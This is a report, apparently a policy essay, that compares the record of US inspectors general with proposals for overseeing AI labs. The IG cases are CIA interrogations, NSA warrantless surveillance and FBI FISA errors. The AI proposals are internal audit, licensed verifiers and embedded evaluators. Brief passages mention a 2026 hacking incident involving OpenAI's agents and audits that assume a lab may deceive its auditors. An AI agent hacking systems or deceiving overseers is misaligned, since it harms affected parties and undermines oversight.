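The 2022 rules on acting inspectors general have held up much better than the notice rule. Under these rules, an office's deputy takes charge unless the president picks someone else who qualifies. Goldsmith wrote in *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* (Executive Functions, spring 2026) that, as far as he could tell, Trump had followed this rule every time and had written to Congress to explain each choice. Trump still insisted in the letters that they were not "a concession that the Congress can limit my power to remove any officer".

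As a result, career staff have run most of the vacant offices, but the rule doesn't protect any particular one of them. At the Education Department, the acting inspector general, René Rocque, told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of job cuts. Trump replaced Rocque with an employee of another inspector general's office, which the law allows.

It also doesn't restrict whom the president may nominate as a permanent inspector general. By the spring of 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees, including those for the Defense Department, the CIA and the intelligence community. Goldsmith described the eight as unusually political on the whole, with close ties to the president or the heads of the agencies they oversee. He blamed the Senate for confirming them, and came to prefer having career staff fill in during vacancies over having permanent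 inspectors general like these.

### The intelligence community's office since January 2025

Thomas Monheim, whom the Senate confirmed as inspector general in 2021, left while Biden was still president. Tamara Johnson then ran the office as acting inspector general until October 2025, when the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox. Trump never had to give notice of a removal, because Monheim had already left and Johnson was only serving in an acting role.

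During Johnson's term, Director Gabbard placed one of her own advisers in the inspector general's office. The law leaves hiring there to the inspector general so that the Director cannot choose the people who investigate her. The removal rules do not cover this kind of placement because nobody is dismissed. It can do damage even if the adviser never interferes with a case, because employees may hesitate to report the Director to an office where her adviser works. For most of Johnson's term, the office was handling a complaint about Gabbard.

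Fox, too, had advised Gabbard. The limits on acting inspectors general did not apply to him because the Senate had confirmed him. He inherited the complaint about his former boss.

Gabbard's resignation in May 2026 did not end Fox's appointment, and the Director's powers over his office passed to Bill Pulte, the acting Director.

### Have the offices been hollowed out?

Critics of the administration point to funding and staffing as well as dismissals. At the start of October 2025 the administration cut off funding for the council that supports more than 70 inspectors general. The council's website went down, along with an archive of tens of thousands of reports and more than two dozen inspector general sites with information for whistleblowers, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. At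 the end of that year 29 of the 72 federal inspector general posts were vacant, including 55 per cent of the 38 that the president fills, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. Most of the vacancies arose after Biden left office, though some were older. The administration has also limited hiring in the remaining offices.

Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, found that inspector general offices in cabinet departments issued 15 per cent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. They also described cancelled reports and deleted web pages. The 43-day government shutdown may explain some of the fall, because it took up almost a quarter of the six months they measured, and few audits make progress while the people being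 audited are off work. Figures for the second half of the fiscal year will be a fairer test.

Reviews that an office decides not to open are harder to count. In Goldsmith's account, the Justice Department inspector general's office declined to investigate allegedly political firings at the FBI, partly because of "limited resources". The Defense Department inspector general's staff proposed to evaluate how the military chose its targets in strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. Platte Moring, whom Trump had nominated to replace Storch, froze the proposal. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become "highly political".

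Then in September 2026 Moring published a report on the Iran war that embarrassed those same leaders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had denied that the war was causing a shortage of munitions. Citing the department's own acquisition office, Moring reported that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". The report also put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion up to 29 June and confirmed that Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American bases in eight countries. Trump called the claim about munitions "mostly fake news".

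Goldsmith (2026) argues in *Inspectors General Live!* that the report shows inspectors general can still hold an administration to account, although he accepts that they are weaker overall. He attributes the report mainly to Congress, which requires a lead inspector general to report every quarter on any overseas military operation that lasts more than 60 days. In June, the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) Office of Inspector General had announced in its *Press Releases* that it was starting "legally mandated" oversight of the war. Hegseth might have tried to stop the report on national security grounds, but he would then have had to explain himself to Congress.

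The same requirement had worked in 2019, when Trump told his acting defense secretary to stop such reports. Glenn Fine, then the Defense Department's acting inspector general, replied that the law required him to publish them, and he continued to do so.

Moring's two decisions are the most useful evidence because the same official made both under the same president. He published the report that the law required but shelved a review that was optional. Other cases fit the pattern. Steven Stebbins, a career official who led the office before Moring, completed a report very critical of Hegseth's conduct in the "Signalgate" affair at the request of both parties' leaders on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security told Congress in March 2026 that Secretary Kristi Noem's team had "systematically obstructed" his office's work, though Goldsmith suspects the White House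 already wanted her out.

The Labor Department is an exception. Its inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman whom Trump nominated, investigated Trump's labor secretary for alleged travel fraud and improper grants. Goldsmith could not explain why the White House allowed it. A political appointee may turn out to be more independent than expected, but nobody can count on it.

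An AI lab's charter could list the subjects its overseer must report on and when the reports are due. The overseer would then not have to choose to start an unwelcome inquiry, and the chief executive would have to break a rule to prevent one.

Intelligence inspectors general benefit less from this kind of duty, because they work largely in secret. Anyone could read Moring's report and compare it with what Hegseth had said. But when Fox declines to open an inquiry into a compartmented programme, the only outsiders who could object are the few members of Congress who know the programme exists.

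## What have intelligence inspectors general uncovered, and what was kept from them?

Intelligence inspectors general have written some of the most detailed accounts of wrongdoing inside secret programmes, but in the best-known cases somebody first told them where to look. When nobody did, as with the warrantless surveillance that began in October 2001, they learned of the programme late, and one office learned of it from a newspaper.

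### The CIA's interrogation programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. In August 2002 its interrogators began to waterboard one of them, Abu Zubaydah, pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he felt he was drowning. John Helgerson had become the CIA's inspector general that April, but his office first heard of the programme in November, from the head of clandestine operations. Two months later the same official reported that interrogators had used unauthorised methods on another prisoner, and asked for an investigation. Some employees had separately told the office that they feared human rights violations at one of the prisons.

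CIA Inspector General Helgerson reviewed two years of detentions and finished his report, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*, on 7 May 2004. It describes mock executions and the use of a handgun, a power drill, and smoke to make prisoners vomit, apparently all without authorisation. One detainee died after four days of custody and brutal interrogation. Interrogators also applied water to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times, and used much more water than the Justice Department's legal approval described.

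Helgerson's staff could examine evidence that no outsider had seen. In May 2003 they went to watch 92 videotapes of interrogations. Eleven were blank, two more were almost blank and two were broken. The staff compared the tapes with the written logs and found that 21 hours were missing from the tapes, including two waterboarding sessions. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, by then the head of clandestine operations, ordered the destruction of all the tapes. The inspector general's right to see records did not stop the agency from destroying them. An AI lab's overseer would face the same problem with training logs, which are much easier to destroy than tapes.

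The report had mixed results. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, suspended the harshest techniques in June 2004 while lawyers reviewed them. The Justice Department approved them again in May 2005, in opinions that cited Helgerson's findings. The CIA last used waterboarding in March 2003 but continued to use other techniques until 2007. President Obama banned them in January 2009. By then, a jury had convicted a CIA contractor, David Passaro, of assaulting the detainee who died.

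Helgerson, the CIA Inspector General, was able to establish what interrogators did, but he concluded that it was hard to measure whether particular techniques had drawn out information that the agency could not have obtained otherwise. This left the argument over whether the programme worked unsettled, and an agency that wanted to continue it could still claim that the results justified it.

### The search of the Senate's computers

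The Senate Intelligence Committee later conducted its own study of the interrogation programme. Its staff worked in a CIA-provided building, on CIA computers, with a shared drive that was supposed to be theirs alone. CIA officials suspected that the staff had obtained an internal document the agency had not meant to give them, and agency employees searched the drive to find out how.

John Brennan, then CIA director, told the committee's leaders about the search in January 2014, and the agency's inspector general, David Buckley, began to investigate that month. In March the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, made the accusation public on the Senate floor. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers.

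Buckley published a summary of his findings in July. He found that five employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, had improperly accessed the committee's drive or caused others to do so. The three specialists had shown a "lack of candor" when his investigators interviewed them. Buckley also found that the CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders.

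But Brennan, not Buckley, decided what would happen to the five employees. He appointed an accountability board of two outsiders and three CIA officers, chaired by former senator Evan Bayh. In January 2015 the board recommended that the agency punish none of the five. It disputed some of Buckley's findings and argued that the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed who could look at what. It thought the employees had acted reasonably in investigating a possible security breach.

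The board had a point about the missing agreement, since it is hard to punish people for breaking an unwritten rule. But its verdict is less convincing because Brennan chose the members, most of whom worked for him, to review a finding that embarrassed him. Because an inspector general can only recommend, an agency head can respond to an unwelcome finding by ordering a second inquiry and then act on whichever result he prefers.

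Buckley left the same month, for a job in the private sector. His departure began the CIA's long wait for another confirmed inspector general.

### Errors in the FBI's surveillance applications

The FBI usually needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. The target does not see the application and so cannot dispute its facts.

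Between October 2016 and June 2017 the FBI obtained four successive orders against Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, did not discover them. Politicians had argued about the orders for months before he opened a review in March 2018, and both the Attorney General and members of Congress had asked him to look into them. He could contribute access to the files, which the politicians lacked. Only 15 months earlier, his office had won its long dispute with the FBI over records.

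Horowitz's staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. In December 2019 he reported 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had given information to another government agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, had altered an email so that it appeared to confirm Page had never been a source for that agency.

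His conclusions did not fully suit either party. He thought the FBI had enough reason to open its investigation of the campaign, and he found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led it to do so. But he did not accept the explanations officials gave for the errors.

Horowitz then checked other applications to see whether such errors were usual. FBI agents must keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. He selected 29 applications from eight field offices. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of them, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. In a fuller report in September 2021, he counted more than 400 breaches of this procedure in the 29 applications. He also found that files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more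 than 7,000 applications the FBI had made since 2015.

The department told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered only four material, meaning important enough to bear on the court's decision. But the checks on accuracy had failed across the FBI, which the Page case alone could not have shown.

This inquiry had more visible consequences than the other two. The FBI's director ordered more than 40 changes to procedure and training. The Justice Department conceded that the last two orders against Page were invalid, and Clinesmith pleaded guilty and received probation. It helped that the inspector general could publish most of what he found, and that the surveillance court, which had been misled, could demand answers from the FBI.

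### The surveillance programme of October 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications into and out of the United States without a court order. The law normally required the surveillance court to approve such wiretaps inside the country. Bush also let the NSA collect records of telephone calls and internet traffic in bulk, including who had called whom and when.

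The White House controlled who could know about the surveillance program. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, needed its permission to tell members of Congress, judges of the surveillance court or his own inspector general. The dates below come from press coverage of the Justice Department's review and from two later inspector general reports, the Offices of Inspectors General's *Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. II* (2009) and the NSA Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (working draft, March 2009).

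| Person or office | Gained access | Time since the programme began |
|---|---|---|
| NSA general counsel | 4 October 2001 | Same day |
| Leaders of the intelligence committees | 25 October 2001 | Three weeks |
| Presiding judge of the surveillance court | 31 January 2002 | Almost four months |
| NSA inspector general | 13 August 2002 | Ten months |
| Most other judges of the surveillance court | 9 January 2006 | More than four years |
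| Justice Department inspector general | November 2006 | Five years |
| Inspector general of the Director's office | 2008 | At least six years |

The programme ended in early 2007, before the last of these officials could see it.

According to the NSA's general counsel at the time, Bush himself would not allow the agency's inspector general to learn of the programme any sooner. Hayden did not remember the reason, but thought it had been inappropriate to include the inspector general while operations were unsettled and nobody knew how long they would last. Joel Brenner, who became inspector general only in April 2002, suggested that the White House or the NSA's leaders might not have wanted to tell a newcomer or the acting inspector general before him about the programme. By that August, Hayden wanted regular oversight and had to "make a case" for it to the White House.

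Hayden's reason is understandable for the first few weeks after a terrorist attack but much weaker for ten months, since an unsettled operation is the kind most likely to go wrong. The NSA's lawyers did review the programme from the beginning, but they also had to help run it.

### What the NSA's inspector general found once inside

Brenner was useful almost as soon as he gained access. Some NSA employees had unknowingly broken the terms of the president's authorisation, which was so secret that few if any of the people carrying it out could read it. David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, refused to let them see its terms. In December 2002 Brenner advised Hayden to give the staff written instructions, and did not recommend punishing anyone. Hayden issued the first instructions in March 2003.

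In February 2003, the NSA Inspector General recounts, his office also learned of violations that the agency had not reported to its overseers because none of them was cleared to read the report. Until then, the NSA's quarterly reports to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House body that looks for illegal intelligence activities, had stated that Hayden knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what they described. From March 2003 the reports added an exception for anything disclosed to the president, and the NSA sent violations directly to the president's lawyers. This made the reports more accurate, but the board still could not see the violations, and its members never gained access to the programme. They could, however, read the report on interrogation. The CIA Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004) confirms that Helgerson sent it to the board's chairman,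 Brent Scowcroft, at his request.

During the programme, Brenner and his successor issued 12 formal reports and drafted 14 notices of violations for the president's counsel. They found careless record-keeping, some collection that should have stopped sooner and one case of unauthorised collection caused by a typing error, but no intentional misuse. In 2006 they checked a sample of the domestic telephone numbers and internet addresses that the NSA was monitoring, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent had links to al-Qaeda, its associates or international terrorist threats inside the country.

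These reviews tested whether the NSA was following the president's orders, but not whether those orders were lawful, which Brenner lacked the documents to assess. In December 2003 he asked Addington for the Justice Department's legal opinions on the programme. Addington replied that the request should come from Hayden, so Brenner wrote to ask Hayden to seek permission.

John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions alone, without the usual review by colleagues. His own superior did not know of the programme and later told investigators he was "surprised" to learn of Yoo's role from the press. After Yoo left in 2003, his successors found that he had overlooked a relevant part of the surveillance law and had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. In March 2004 they concluded that the way the NSA was collecting internet data in bulk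 was unlawful.

Bush renewed the programme that month without the Justice Department's approval, and several senior officials prepared to resign. He then withdrew the authority for the internet collection, and the NSA stopped it on 26 March. The surveillance court approved a similar collection in July.

Until then the NSA's leaders and their inspector general had considered the internet collection legal. The inspector general knew about the programme and could examine how it operated, but he interpreted its orders the same way the agency did. The Justice Department's new lawyers saw the problem because they could read the legal opinions and had not helped write them. An overseer who can check only whether staff follow instructions may find nothing wrong with a programme even if the instructions themselves are unlawful.

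### The inspectors general who were left outside

*The New York Times* revealed the programme on 16 December 2005. Members of Congress immediately asked for investigations, and 39 of them wrote to the Defense Department's inspector general, who passed their letter to the NSA's.

Two Justice Department offices could have investigated the department's role in the eavesdropping programme. In January 2006 its inspector general, Glenn Fine, said that the programme's legality was outside his jurisdiction and referred the matter to the Office of Professional Responsibility, which examines how the department's lawyers give legal advice. That office opened an inquiry and asked for security clearances. On 9 May it learned that they had been denied, according to Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program* (2006). The office's head, Marshall Jarrett, wrote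 to Representative Maurice Hinchey that without clearances his staff had been unable to make "any meaningful progress". Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later told senators that President Bush had made the decision.

Fine then asked on 20 October for clearances to conduct his own review. The White House approved them in November, after the opposition Democrats won control of Congress, according to CBS News' *Secret U.S. Wiretapping Program Eyed*. His review would cover how the department handled the information it received from the NSA and whether it followed the rules. It was not expected to decide whether the programme was constitutional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA spy program is under review*. The office responsible for the legal question therefore had no access for most of 2006, and Fine's office, which gained access later, did not consider that question its job.

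The Director's office offers the clearest example of an inspector general who had a right but lacked the information to use it. Edward Maguire was its inspector general from its early days in 2005. The Director's office prepared 12 of the terrorist threat assessments that Bush used to renew the programme, and Hayden, by then the Director's deputy, approved seven of them. Maguire's staff learned of the programme only when they read about it in the newspaper that December. Soon afterwards, the NSA's inspector general told them that his office was already overseeing it, and Hayden told Maguire the same. Maguire's staff did not gain access until 2008.

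Maguire's office could not have demanded the files in 2005 because it did not know they existed. The White House could keep them from him just by leaving his name off a list, without anyone having to refuse a request.

Maguire's office gave its own view of the remedy in 2009, after an executive order had required the heads of intelligence agencies to give their inspectors general any information they needed to do their work. The Offices of Inspectors General concluded that oversight staff in the Director's office now had enough authority and resources to supervise closely held programmes, "assuming timely notification". The difficulty is that oversight staff still depended on being told about these programmes in time, and the 2010 law that created the intelligence community inspector general did not change that.

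People occasionally noticed traces of the programme. James Baker, the Justice Department lawyer who handled applications to the surveillance court, gained access to it only after he found "strange, unattributed" language in one of them. The programme also had a budget, a staff and a list of everyone with clearance for it. An inspector general who could routinely read the master lists of clearances and spending might have found it without being told. In an AI lab, the equivalent records would show who has access to each model and which projects use large amounts of computing power.

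### The joint review of 2009

In July 2008 Congress ordered the inspector general of every agency that had taken part in the programme to review it. Five offices did so and interviewed about 200 people. A year later they published a summary, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009).

Fine's office produced the sharpest criticism. It found that the White House had given so few people at the Justice Department access to the programme that the department could not properly check whether it was legal. The secrecy had also damaged the department's relations with the surveillance court, because information from the programme was appearing in applications to judges who did not know about the programme. The office recommended that the department review past terrorism trials in case prosecutors had failed to give defendants evidence that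 came from the programme.

Helgerson's former office, the CIA inspector general's, found that the CIA had used the NSA's information for years without any procedure for judging how useful it was. The office therefore could not say whether the programme had helped the agency much. Secrecy, which had made the programme harder to oversee, had also made it harder to use. Too few CIA analysts had access, and those who did complained that they had received little training.

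Addington, Yoo, Tenet, former Attorney General John Ashcroft and former White House chief of staff Andrew Card were among those who knew most, but they declined to speak to the investigators or did not respond. They had all left the government by then, and the inspectors general had no ready way to make them answer. Fine's office therefore could not establish whether Ashcroft fully knew what Yoo was telling the White House, or how hard he had pressed for more of his staff to gain access. Overseers who arrive while a programme is running can question people who still work for the agency, instead of depending on former officials' willingness to talk seven years later.

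The review changed little about the programme itself, because the NSA had already moved the surveillance under court orders. It mainly corrected the record.

### Pressure on inspectors general, and misconduct by them

In 2007 Hayden, the head of the CIA, had one of his lawyers, Robert Deitz, examine the work of the agency's inspector general, Helgerson, who had criticised both the interrogation programme and the agency's performance before the September 11 attacks. CIA officers had complained that Helgerson's investigations were slow and unfair to them.

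Such complaints deserve a hearing, since a long investigation can end a career even if it finds nothing. Hayden was the wrong person to arrange one, though, because he ran the agency Helgerson was investigating. In early 2008 Helgerson agreed to several reasonable changes, including an ombudsman to receive complaints about his office, and he kept his job until he retired in 2009. But his staff had learned that an unwelcome report could lead the agency's head to investigate them.

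In 2016 a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies found that George Ellard, who signed the NSA's part of the 2009 review, had retaliated against an NSA employee by denying him a job. A directive that President Obama issued in 2012 lets intelligence employees appeal to such a panel if they believe their agency has punished them for reporting wrongdoing. The NSA's director proposed to dismiss Ellard, who appealed to the Defense Department. The department reportedly overturned the finding.

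The panel shows that inspectors general can be willing to judge one of their own. Its weakness was that the accused official's own department made the final decision. Either the official who received complaints had punished a whistleblower, or a panel of experienced investigators had wrongly concluded that he had, and neither possibility was reassuring for an employee deciding whether to come forward.

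In late 2017 the intelligence community inspector general's office placed Dan Meyer on leave. He ran its programme for whistleblowers, which taught employees how to report wrongdoing and helped protect them from reprisals. Wayne Stone, the acting inspector general, had made allegations against him, and a disciplinary panel drawn from five other inspectors general's offices considered the case. In January 2018 Meyer said publicly that he was suffering reprisals for his disclosures about the failure to carry out Obama's directive. He lost his job that March.

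Outsiders had little basis for judging who was right. The office had no confirmed inspector general between March 2017 and May 2018, so an acting official had to settle a bitter internal dispute. Meyer's removal also left many employees without the person they would have asked for advice before filing a complaint. The office received the complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president fifteen months after Michael Atkinson took over.

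### Whether recommendations lead to change

Agencies usually accept recommendations about procedure. In May 2004 Brenner reported that the surveillance programme still lacked written rules for several important tasks, such as approving targets and reporting violations. The NSA acted on all four of his recommendations. The FBI accepted all nine recommendations in Horowitz's report on the Page applications.

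An agency can accept a recommendation without doing what it says. When Brenner's office reviewed the programme's security, it recommended a formal survey of how outsiders might detect the operation. The NSA never conducted one, but the inspector general decided that other steps had met the recommendation's purpose, which may well have been sensible. A count of closed recommendations therefore measures agreement between an agency and its inspector general, not whether the original problems were fixed. The FBI had rules for checking its applications from 2001 onward, yet Horowitz still found hundreds of breaches two decades later.

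Changes to who holds power or keeps a job are rarer. One of Brenner's investigations, into a breakdown that caused the NSA to violate a court order, led directly to the programme's manager being replaced. The five employees in the Senate case kept their jobs. The CIA's interrogators resumed most of their techniques, and the lawyers who had approved those techniques faced no charges. An inspector general's report seems to lead to punishment mainly when it reveals something a prosecutor can prove in court, like an altered email or a beating.

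### What the known cases leave out

Cases like these are a poor sample of the office's work, because the public learned of them through leaks, lawsuits, a feud with the Senate and an election campaign. When an inspector general persuades a manager to drop a bad plan, there may be no published report, and the manager has no reason to mention it. There is even less evidence when planners never start a programme because they expect an inspector general to find it.

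The surveillance case contains one piece of evidence for this second effect. No law required the Attorney General to certify the programme, but Gonzales told the inspectors general that the White House had wanted the certification partly because it would be valuable for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the programme. The prospect of a review therefore led officials to obtain a signature in October 2001, but it did not lead them to ask more than one lawyer whether the programme was legal.

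Even finished reports can remain secret for years. Brenner completed his report on the programme's missing procedures in May 2004. The NSA sent it to the Senate Intelligence Committee in May 2006, after the newspaper story, and to the House committee in January 2008. The CIA released a reasonably full version of its 2004 review to the public only in August 2009, as a result of a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union.

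The five inspectors general knew in July 2009 that the NSA was still collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, now under a court order. In their public summary, they could refer to this part of the original programme only as "Other Intelligence Activities". Most people first heard of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the agency's documents, including its inspector general's draft report. A lawsuit by *The New York Times* later forced the government to declassify more of Fine's report. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016) lists 11 pages with newly released text, more than six years after his office finished it.

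Nobody outside government can tell how typical the published reports are. The unpublished ones may contain abuses as serious as these, or they may mostly concern late invoices and missing paperwork. The intelligence committees are better placed to judge because they can also read the secret reports, but they still depend on the inspector general to find the programmes where abuses occur.

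## Who has proposed a comparable overseer for AI labs, and what exists now?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI lab "inspector general" by that name. Most people who want an overseer for the labs have borrowed from company auditing, financial regulation or banking supervision, so the comparison with intelligence agencies is mostly indirect. Some of their proposals would give an overseer powers similar to an inspector general's. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which is the closest existing practice to giving an inspector general access to classified information.

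### Internal audit

The idea of giving AI labs an internal audit team goes back to *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could do most of what people can, and several labs say they are trying to build it. Schuett proposed that each of these labs have a team that continually checks how the lab manages risk. The team would be independent of senior managers and report directly to the board of directors. It would give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and staff could report wrongdoing to it. Schuett warned that there was little empirical evidence for these benefits, and that they depended on auditors who were able and willing to find fault. The CIA's in-house inspectors were often unwilling to find fault because they expected to return to the offices they inspected.

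*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of the proposal. It divides the auditors' work into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behavior. At the system level, they would check who can access the model's weights and whether anyone would notice misuse. At the governance level, they would check whether the right people approved a release and had the right information.

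Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest, but a company can pass one while its controls fail. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident-response policies in 2017, when attackers got in through a vulnerability it knew about and had not fixed. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. In most industries auditors review a high-risk area about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a lab could release three models between audits. For emergencies, Gomez and colleagues suggest reviews that take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance.

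Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to a company's information. Gomez and colleagues accept that an AI lab may want to limit this, for example with secure rooms, time limits or several tiers of access. The most sensitive material might go only to the chief audit executive, while outside specialists work from answers that somebody else has checked. This protects the weights, but one person with access to everything can have time to read very little of it, as can happen when an inspector general enters a compartment without any auditors.

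Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the lab's staff who brings in outside specialists. Under the profession's standards, the board approves the auditor's appointment and removal, so a chief executive cannot dismiss an unwelcome auditor alone, though this protection depends on the board being willing to refuse.

Few labs had promised anything like an inspector general by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and seven got zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 per cent, for committing to "independent internal audit". Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, each got 25 per cent for vaguer promises of independent review. The scores cover only published policies, so some labs may have had auditors they did not mention.

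### Safety teams with an agency's protections

Caputo (2024) makes the proposal that draws most directly on American government, in the Lawfare article *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. The proposal is modeled on the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission rather than on inspectors general, but it deals with the same problem of an official who has to contradict the boss.

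Caputo's main example is OpenAI as it was in October 2024. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to send to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board. The group's membership rotated every year, and company policy did not protect members from removal. If the testers found a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was meant to check the chief executive, but it got its information from people the chief executive had chosen.

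Caputo would make the board ratify these appointments and would protect the members from removal. He would also pay for their work from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth, so that they could oppose a profitable release without risking their salaries. He does not say what would be a good reason to remove someone. He also gives the teams no general right to enter other parts of the company, so they would still be evaluating whatever models they were given.

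The *Slaughter* ruling has since ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission, but it does not stop a company from making such a promise to its staff. OpenAI's own history is a bigger problem for the proposal, because a board that loses a dispute with the chief executive can hardly protect an overseer who reports to it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days he had returned and the board was being replaced. Caputo concedes that good institutions may not be enough.

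### Outside auditors

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, partly on policy, and later founded a nonprofit institute to promote independent audits. In January he told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces labs to work with outside experts and that the labs "kind of write their own rules."

He and more than 30 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes an industry of private commercial and nonprofit auditors. The auditors would check a lab's claims about safety and security against information the public cannot see. Because the word "audit" can cover anything from a week of testing to permanent surveillance, the paper sorts audits into four assurance levels. Level 1 resembles the outside testing that labs already pay for, with limited access and a fixed end. At Level 4, auditors would verify the lab's conduct continuously and assume it might be trying to deceive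 them. Governments could rely on that level of assurance for a treaty.

The grades help readers judge how far to trust an auditor's approval. An intelligence inspector general's twice-yearly statement on access serves a similar purpose, but it has no scale, so readers cannot easily compare one office with another. The weakness of the grades is that a lab that hires its auditor voluntarily can choose a low one or end the contract.

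### Licensed verifiers, and who hires them

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a bipartisan group introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire private firms to audit how they manage risk. These firms, called independent verification organisations, would need a government licence and would report to federal officials.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a group that promotes this model, explains how reporting would have worked under an earlier draft from June. If a lab broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would notify the U.S. Attorney General and the attorneys general of any states that had opted in. These officials could then ask a court for an order or a penalty. An intelligence inspector general whom the Director overrules has no similar way to get the matter before a court.

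OpenAI has endorsed the bill's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But the bill was still changing in December, when Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version set no binding federal safety standards, which would leave verifiers with fewer standards to hold a lab to.

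LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states the main objection in its title. Supporters expect competition to keep private verifiers technically skilled. But if the lab picks its verifier, verifiers compete for the lab's business, and the easiest way to win it may be to ask fewer questions. California's legislature considered a stronger incentive in SB 813, which would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The bill failed this session.

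An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by comparing it with accounting, where companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. The comparison only partly supports the Act, because public companies choose and pay the firms that audit them. A regulator that can punish those auditors keeps them reasonably honest, so a verifier would need to face a real risk of losing its licence.

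Other proposals would change who pays for oversight. An article published by CFR, the foreign policy think tank, argues that AI companies should not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", although they could fund shared testing tools. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Because testing would be tied to release, this body would learn little about models that a lab never meant to release.

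### Evaluators inside the labs

For the same reason, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have to be present throughout a model's development. It points to a hacking incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose long before there was a finished model to test.

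In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access an employee has. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), a coalition of evaluators replied with an open letter setting out its conditions: the same access as a company's own internal assessors, a direct line to the board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation. By law, an intelligence inspector general has some version of each.

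Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

The first large test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened, and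 it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That right is valuable and resembles the inspector general's duty to certify whether access was full. However, an inspector general can also put secret evidence in a classified report to the intelligence committees, while METR's public readers have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence contained.

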